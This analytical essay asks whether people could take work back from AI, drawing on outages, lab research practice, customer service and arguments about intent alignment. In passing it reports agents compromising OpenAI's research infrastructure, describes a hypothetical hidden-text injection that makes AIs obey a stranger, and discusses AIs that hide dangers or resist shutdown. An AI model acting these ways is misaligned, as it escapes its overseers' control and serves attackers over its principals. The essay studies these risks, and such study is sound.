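Italy had an early test of working without AI when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks, after the country's data protection authority acted against the service on 31 March 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their first paper, on about 8,000 users, found that Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. A later version, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers produced more during the ban, while experienced ones fell behind on routine tasks. The larger sample deserves more weight, and neither result looks like a breakdown. The test was limited, though, because more Italians began using tools that hide a computer's location, and ChatGPT had existed for only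 four months.

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave sixteen experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR began a larger study later that year, but in February 2026 it announced that it would have to redesign the study because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Among programmers who were also in the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the true saving is larger.

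METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the reluctance may have been about money. These programmers were unwilling rather than unable to work without AI, since several had done similar tasks by hand a few months before. The finding supports the enrichment paradox model, in which people could go back but prefer not to.

Most outages have lasted hours. ChatGPT failed for much of 10 June 2025 after an update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Someone using it to draft a letter could wait, write it themselves or switch to a rival's chatbot. Switching doesn't always work, because one fault can take down several chatbots at once. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users.

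On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to comply. Within days, the State Department moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was then almost a year old. A federal judge suspended the order in late March and the dispute continued in the courts, so the episode is not a clean measure of how long a full replacement takes.

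Both the days and the six months are estimates for replacing one AI system with another. A chatbot on an office network is easy to replace because staff can keep typing the same questions into the same window. Models on the Pentagon's classified networks take longer to replace because they need security approval and connect to other software. Nobody proposed that officials go back to doing the work themselves, and the order shows dependence on a vendor more clearly than dependence on AI.

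### AI research

AI companies use their own models more heavily than almost anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that for each workday of human labour, the company's research staff ran 3.1 workdays of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

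A small co-adaptation is already visible at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. Traffic on the main internal help channel also fell. The people who ran the sessions still work at OpenAI, so it could probably restore the sessions in a week or two. That would take much longer if those people had left.

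OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report followed in November. By then agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day and completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

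Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer the same research would take without AI. In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the six alone would need 1.7 times as long. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures. By one of them, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by the time people would need to do the work. If people had done the other 74% unaided, the work would take 1.35 times as long if they also did the 26%.

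In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the difference.

| Measure | Published figure | Time needed without AI, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude leads at Anthropic | 26% | 1.35 times |
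| Headcount that OpenAI staff would trade for agents | 40% | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark progress against its past rate | 1.9 times | up to 1.9 times |
| Agent workdays per OpenAI researcher per day | 5.7 | 6.7 times |
| Code changed per OpenAI contributor | about 8 times | 8 times |

The last two rows almost certainly overstate the loss because they count activity, and an agent can run all night and produce something useless. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop". Research also depends on more than code. Economists often model work that needs two inputs equally as the square root of one multiplied by the square root of the other. If research works this way, eight times the code with no improvement in anything else multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8, which is the top of METR's range.

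The other estimates have weaknesses too. OpenAI's respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and none of them actually had to dismiss a colleague. Claude produced some of the ratings behind Anthropic's 26%, and the calculation ignores Claude's help with the remaining work and the time people spent supervising Claude. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Grendel1209 argued that OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI but running barely more experiments each. That is a fair point, but a shortage of computers could also limit the number of experiments, however fast the code is written.

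Together, the figures suggest that AI research would continue without agents but take between one and a half and three times as long. People did this work without agents two years ago, and most of them are still in the same jobs.

The answer could change if agents start to supply the ideas. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. More researchers can make up for slow typing, but it is harder to say how many it would take to come up with an insight that an agent had supplied.

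### What OpenAI did when it had to stop

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its isolated environments for training models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Researchers adapted their work to the new restrictions.

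On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the computing power that this kind of training used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If these figures are right, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only 2% or 3%.

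OpenAI adjusted to the restriction within a week by giving the computers other work. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to pause one model, but it suggests that such a pause may not slow the whole company down. It provides little evidence about working by hand, because OpenAI restricted where models could run and train, and researchers could still use other agents to write their code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours

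Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising it means rewriting every step in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude agents did this in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

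A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 32,500 hours, or about eighteen working years, to read the result. Keeping up as the agents wrote would have taken nearly 370 people reading eight hours a day. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean checks the steps and a mathematician only needs to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should. The theorem fits on one line, but ordinary software has no such short statement of everything it should do, so a computer can't check it as completely. Proofs in ordinary prose also need people to read them. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-written mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, the day after it released them.

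In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They started with a one-sentence sketch of the route, 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first attempt. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and no researcher steered them. The new proof was about 1.9 million lines, a seventh as long as the first.

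People could have done this, though far more slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalise the theorem in 2024 and expected it to take years. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explained that his team is following a more modern proof, while the agents used a 1995 account of the original argument. If a skilled person can write 100 lines of finished Lean a day, 1.9 million lines would take about 80 working years, or two years for a team of forty. Forty such specialists exist, though they would be hard to assemble. The first proof, at 13 million lines, would have taken the same team about fourteen years, mostly because it was needlessly long.

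If the agents disappeared, the finished proof would remain valid, because anyone can run the checker. Updating it would be harder, because new versions of Lean and its mathematical library often break old proofs, and somebody would have to repair millions of lines that no person has read. Mathematicians could avoid this by keeping the old versions of both, but then they couldn't easily build new work on the proof.

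Supervision would be the hardest part for people to take over. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. If each agent issued one command a minute and a person needed ten seconds to judge it, 167 people would have to be watching at all times. A team this size can therefore run only under automatic supervision. Stopping the team is safe, though, since an unfinished proof harms nobody.

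### Customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and settled queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes when people handled them.

Those figures are hard to reconcile. At eleven minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for 2,600 people. Seven hundred would be enough only if each handled nearly four chats at once. Service staff do handle more than one chat at a time, so the true number is probably between 700 and 2,600.

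If Klarna's assistant stopped, people would still handle the other third of chats, but 77,000 more would arrive every day than they could answer. A one-hour outage would leave about 3,200 customers waiting. The assistant could clear that backlog soon after it returned, because software can hold thousands of conversations at once, whereas the NATS software had little spare capacity. If the outage lasted a month, Klarna would be far past the throughput cliff and would have to close the chat service to most customers or hire very quickly.

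A single company whose AI failed could hire people to replace it, because outsourcing firms employ hundreds of thousands of service staff and new recruits need weeks of training rather than years. Klarna partly reversed course in 2025 and began recruiting people again, when its chief executive said it had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. But the same staff couldn't cover for every company at once. If AI handled two-thirds of an industry's chats and employers had kept only enough people for the rest, the industry would have to triple its service staff on the day the models failed.

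Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, while AI agents handled about half of its customers' conversations. If the number of questions has not changed, the remaining staff could handle roughly 56% of them without the AI agents. Salesforce moved hundreds of the other support workers into different jobs and could presumably ask them to help in an emergency.

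Heavy use of AI is a poor indicator of this kind of dependence. OpenAI reported that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of Codex, measured by the text it produced, rose 32-fold among its customer support staff and 13-fold among its lawyers. The lawyers may just have found a better way to search contracts. A legal department becomes dependent when it takes on more contracts than its lawyers could read themselves, or promises to return them in a day.

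### From a slowdown to a breakdown

The 40% trade that OpenAI's staff considered as a hypothetical shows how a company might get there. Suppose two companies each have ten engineers, and agents make each engineer 1.7 times as productive. One keeps all ten and produces 17 units of work where it used to produce 10. The other cuts the team to six and still produces about 10. If the agents become unavailable, the first falls back to 10, which was enough for its customers a few years earlier. The second falls to 6 and has to find four engineers who can learn the program quickly. If its customers expect 10 units because every competitor supplies that many, some will leave before the new engineers are ready.

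The first company is safer only until its customers rely on the 17. Its program also grows faster, so the ten engineers may have to spend all their time on maintenance once the agents are gone.

Nobody has published a count of the companies that have made the second choice. The evidence so far covers usage, output and some staff cuts, and comes mainly from companies that sell AI and benefit from looking transformed by it. OpenAI said in September that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, researchers may supervise projects that none of them could carry out. That is a forecast, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

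Forecasts about public services are even more uncertain. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that power, water and transport operators built their security around decisions made at human speed. They imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, maintenance tickets and network notes, then recommends which equipment to switch. In their scenario, an attacker tampers with one of those sources and a tired engineer accepts an unsafe recommendation. They want operators to limit what such an assistant may do, require human approval and keep a way to undo its actions.

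If a grid operator lost an assistant like this today, its engineers could still diagnose faults using the manuals, the tickets and the control room, though it would take them longer. That would change if the operator cut engineers, or if the assistant's notes became the only current record of the network, as the database did in the warehouses.

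## Does it help if the AI does what its principals want?

Even an AI assistant that never made a mistake could leave a grid operator unable to manage without it. Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. An aligned AI would not resist being shut down, which would remove one of the field's main worries. But there is a simple argument that alignment would not keep people able to take the work back.

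### The argument

1. Principals choose each redesign around the AI for good reasons.
2. Each redesign removes something that human operation needs.
3. Nobody decides on the total.
4. Past some point, an order to stop the AI would do more harm than the person giving it can accept.
5. An intent-aligned AI would obey the order, but it cannot make the order affordable.
6. So intent alignment does not preserve the ability to take control back.

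Suppose a group of hospitals has an aligned AI assign its beds, write its staff rosters and order its drugs. Over five years the managers close the bed office, cut the drug stock from three weeks to two days and book operations closer together. Each change saves money or lets them treat more patients. When they later find a reason to stop the AI, it stops at once and hands over its files. The next morning nobody knows which wards have free beds, and two days later the drugs start to run out.

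The redesigns make an order to stop the AI harder to justify long before they make it impossible. Suppose the managers fear an error by the AI that would do £200 million of harm. If stopping the AI costs £2 million, they should do so once they think the error is more than 1% likely. If the redesigns raise the cost to £80 million, the error has to be more than 40% likely, and above £200 million even certainty would not justify the order. Early evidence of danger is usually weak, so managers may no longer consider the order well before its cost reaches £200 million.

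Two of the premises are stronger than the argument needs. The conclusion would still follow if the managers had redesigned the hospitals out of laziness. Their good reasons matter because they show that the outcome doesn't require anyone, including the AI, to behave badly. The argument also doesn't need every redesign to make the hospitals harder for humans to run. An AI may make them easier to run by writing down a procedure that only one employee knew, and the conclusion still follows as long as the losses outweigh such gains.

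### Where the argument comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. For example, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI replaces both, the government has less reason to look after its people.

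Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms and states to delegate, and that each can follow its own incentives without anyone planning the result. They note that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. They say that aligning individual AIs is "not sufficient", because society can drift away from human interests while every AI does its own job as specified. But they are mainly concerned that institutions will stop serving people, and they barely discuss what society would lose by stopping the AI. They do say that limits on AI sacrifice value, which gives companies a reason to evade the limits.

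*Can't we just unplug it?*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to arguing for the premise about the order to stop. Its author had visited Britain's Foreign Office, where officials asked whether they could unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The essay describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug, a quality it calls "un-unpluggability". The system might gain power too quickly, hide its dangers, have many backups, defend itself, spread, or have other valuable things depend on it. In the last case, removing the system damages those things, so the people who value them have a reason to resist. The essay therefore asks who the "we" in its title is.

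The essay sets aside whether the AI wants to avoid shutdown, so its point about dependence applies to an aligned AI too. It compares this dependence to life's reliance on oxygen. The oxygen that early photosynthesis released was poisonous to much of the life of the time, but most organisms now need it. Land animals also rely on the ozone layer that formed from that oxygen, and have little resistance to the radiation the layer blocks. The essay says society could plausibly come to depend on AI in a similar way, but that it is hard to predict how or how much.

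Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain most clearly, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, why a right to stop an AI may be worthless in practice. They point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and its access to the machine, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", and observe that individually reasonable delegations can add up to a loss of influence.

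Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that this will happen. They say that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures can make stopping easier, but they offer no measurements. They reserve "permanent disempowerment" for cases with no realistic way back, so the term would not cover a hospital group that needed eighteen months to reopen its bed office.

None of the three works shows in any detail how a redesign removes what people need. Cases such as Askul's warehouses and the seven terminals at NATS are better evidence of that.

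### Would an aligned AI give a warning?

The premise that nobody decides how much fallback to give up in total looks weakest inside a single organisation. An AI with access to every budget could track what the hospitals had given up and tell the managers each year how many beds they could still run by hand. The wholesaler whose managers each cut one part of its fallback needed only someone who could see all four parts.

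Whether an aligned AI would do this depends on what it is aligned with. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that researchers have proposed aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. If a manager asks for a 5% cut in the cost of rosters, an AI can comply by ending the half-hour overlap between shifts, when nurses hand over on paper. The manager is pleased with the cut, but would probably have objected if the AI had explained that the overlap also kept the paper system working. An AI that looks after the manager's interests would mention this, so the argument is strongest against an AI that only follows instructions.

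A warning achieves less when much of the loss would fall on other organisations. Suppose a drug wholesaler pays £100,000 a year for a fallback and expects an outage once in twenty years. Without the fallback, an outage would cost the wholesaler £1 million and its customers another £3 million. The fallback therefore saves the wholesaler an average of £50,000 a year, and the wholesaler and its customers together £200,000. The wholesaler's AI can report these figures correctly, and the wholesaler will still want to close the fallback. A hundred wholesalers with aligned AIs could all receive accurate warnings and still close their fallbacks. An AI working for a regulator could add up the losses and recommend a rule, but the rule would have no effect until somebody passed it.

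Großmann argues more generally that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems can do harm. Großmann cites an experiment in which teams of AI agents, built from models trained on the same written principles, met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics. Großmann admits that neither this study nor similar ones show that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The wholesalers are a cleaner example, because the harm follows from their costs.

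People may also hear a warning and still decide against a fallback, as NATS and the panel did with the extra typists. Managers who do this still lose the ability to take the work back, but that is much less troubling because they chose it.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, treat people as onlookers and include only feedbacks that make the problem worse. Jedlička expects strikes, political movements and open conflict, and points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries with different laws and institutions would also adopt AI at different speeds, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

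This is a good objection to any claim that the outcome is inevitable. Resistance can even preserve a fallback by accident. If a union bargaining over wages and jobs keeps 300 of 1,000 clerks employed, it also keeps 30% of the manual capacity.

However, resistance works best before the redesigns, because afterwards many of the people with most to lose oppose it. Jedlička expects workers and companies that rely on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which fits the argument of the un-unpluggability essay. A patient whose operation depends on the hospital's AI may dislike it and still oppose switching it off. The historical examples are also mixed, since Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

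### Could the AI help people rebuild?

If the hospital managers decided to return the work to people, an aligned AI could do more than warn them. It could also write the manuals, train new bed managers, order more stock and check the new staff's decisions against its own. Suppose rebuilding takes eighteen months without the AI and nine with it. While the AI keeps running, no patient goes without a bed. If the hospitals need 150 extra staff at £45,000 a year, nine months of their wages come to about £5 million, far less than the £80 million that an immediate stop would cost.

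Park and colleagues' model of skill loss leaves out this kind of help. An AI tutor that doubled how fast people learn would halve the recovery time in the model.

The premise that an aligned AI cannot make stopping practical therefore holds for an order to stop now, but not for an order to stop in nine months. The managers might need to stop immediately because the vendor fails, a court bans the product or attackers get into the system. They might also begin to suspect that the AI is not aligned. They could not then rely on the manuals it wrote or the training it gave staff, since a misaligned AI could have made them bad on purpose. So people can use an AI to help rebuild a process that humans can run only while they trust it, and that is when they have the least reason to start.

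The other difficulty is money, because the 150 staff would cost £6.75 million a year after the rebuilding for work the AI does better. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls the point at which institutions can no longer justify such spending a "reversibility threshold", but does not estimate where it lies for any real system. For the hospitals, the threshold would depend on whether patients, insurers or the government were willing to pay for a slower service as a safeguard.

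Großmann mentions a proposal to train AI agents to preserve the ability to perform future tasks. An agent trained this way might decline to close the bed office, or might keep its records in a form that people could use. Großmann thinks this can limit side effects in controlled settings but would be much harder to do in society at large. Even a hospital has thousands of possible future tasks, and somebody would have to decide which abilities were worth preserving.

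### Swapping one AI for another

Perhaps people do not need to be able to run the hospitals, as long as they can replace a bad AI with a better one. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without being able to do the job themselves. If another AI can forecast demand equally well, a two-day drug stock is still enough and the managers still need no bed office, so these co-adaptations are harmless.

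This objection is better than the others, and I think it succeeds for most purposes. When the American government turned against one AI company in 2026, the State Department moved its chatbot to another company's model within days. A spare AI is also likely to cost less than spare staff. If the hospitals' AI costs £3 million a year, running a rival's alongside it might cost another £3 million, which is less than half the wages of the 150 staff. The rival could take over within hours. Alignment helps because an aligned AI will hand over its records and will not sabotage its successor. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a lasting arrangement with AI as one in which people can still correct, restrict and replace it.

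Swapping still takes preparation, because the rival must be able to read the hospitals' data and have practised on real cases. Somebody also has to judge which AI is better, which gets harder if nobody on the staff has written a roster in ten years. The managers could compare results, such as waiting times and deaths, but these take months to accumulate and may not reveal a rare error. A third AI could judge, as long as it did not share the weaknesses of the other two.

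### Four AIs with one flaw

Suppose a country's food distributors use AIs from four developers, and each distributor keeps another developer's AI as a backup. All four AIs are intent-aligned. Researchers then discover that a certain pattern of words, hidden in an ordinary delivery note, makes any of the four mistake the sender for its principal and try to do what the sender wants. All four AIs and their older versions have this flaw because the developers used similar training data and methods. Fixing it will take three months.

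Shops hold three days of food, and people could plan 15% of the deliveries by hand. If the government orders all the AIs to stop, they will all obey. The stock will then last about three and a half days (3/0.85), and after that the shops will receive 15% of what they need until the repair is ready. If the distributors replace their AIs, the new ones will have the same flaw. The government will probably leave the AIs running, try to filter the messages and hope that nobody uses the trick on a large scale.

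Filters that look for hidden instructions might not be enough. Großmann cites research in which such filters did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context an AI works from.

As with the X-29's flight computers, shared flaws matter more than the number of backups. If each of four AIs has a one in twenty chance of a flaw in a given year, and the chances are independent, all four will have one in the same year about once in 160,000 years. If one flaw in ten is common to all four, that happens about once in 200 years. Nobody has measured that share for the AIs in use today. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safety checks can also fail together if they rely on the same model, data or mistaken assumption.

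The distributors could escape if they had a different kind of machine to fall back on, like the X-29's analog backups. They could keep an older route-planning program that does not read delivery notes, so the trick would not work on it. It might plan 70% of the deliveries, which would mean rationing instead of hunger. The program would need maintenance and current data, but it would cost far less than a staff of human planners. So the thought experiment rules out swapping only if all the AIs share the flaw, the danger cannot wait for a repair, and no simpler machine can do the work. Few processes meet all three conditions today. More will if AI takes over work that ordinary software never did, such as diagnosing patients or negotiating with suppliers.

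### Grids, aircraft and fertiliser

People already direct many processes that they cannot run by hand, as pilots and grid operators do when they set targets for their machines. This fits the definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have control at one level and lack it at another, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

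This is true but incomplete, because people's control over such systems usually includes being able to stop them. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and most kept it on the ground for at least twenty months. Fewer than 400 were in service, so airlines could use other aircraft. In April 2010, volcanic ash closed most of Europe's airspace for about six days. The closure was expensive, but people could wait. If the food distributors stop their AI, they can neither switch to another one nor wait.

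Power grids are a harder case for the argument. No country could accept six days without electricity, yet nobody thinks the automatic governors on its turbines have taken control from the government. A governor does one simple thing that engineers can check completely, so people have no reason to take the task back, and it does not matter that they couldn't. But an AI that decides who gets a hospital bed makes choices that people may later want to make differently, and nobody can check all of them in advance.

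People have depended on older technology without becoming powerless. Roughly half of the world's people eat food that farmers could not grow without synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and a sudden ban would be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues would say that people kept their power because earlier machines still needed people to run them. Workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fight, so even a society that could not give up its machines had to take account of the people who ran them. If AI replaces those people, the historical record is a poor guide to whether dependence will leave people powerless.

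Their reply shows that AI may differ from fertiliser, but also that being unable to go back does not by itself take power away from people, though it does narrow their choices. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit climate change, and fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The un-unpluggability essay uses the same example to show how hard it is to agree on removing something that many people rely on.

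### What "taking control back" has to mean

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what the hospital managers want to be able to do:

| What the managers want to do | Does intent alignment preserve it? |
|---|---|
| Make the AI stop | Yes |
| Change its goals | Yes |
| Replace it with another AI | Yes, if one is ready and lacks the same flaw |
| Return the work to people over nine months while the AI keeps running | Yes, if they trust the AI and can pay |
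| Return the work to people at once, without any AI | No |

The argument works only if "taking control back" means that people start running the process themselves, without help from any AI, before its users suffer harm that the principals cannot accept. The order to do so must also come without enough notice to rebuild. The premises do not support the broader conclusion that an aligned AI leaves people with no control.

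Chin and colleagues add that whether people have control depends on which people you mean. The hospital managers might be able to accept a stop that their patients could not, or the reverse. A company could keep control in every row of the table while the public had no say in any of them, because intent alignment concerns only what the principal wants.

Controlling further AI development requires much less than the last row does. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, expects society's dependence on AI to make restraint look more harmful. It suggests that governments should ideally restrain the development of new systems while letting people keep using existing ones. The hospitals would then keep their AI, and developers would be ordered to stop training new models, which they can do without anyone losing a hospital bed.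 The pause would also give the hospitals time to rebuild a fallback with help from an AI they had tested for years.
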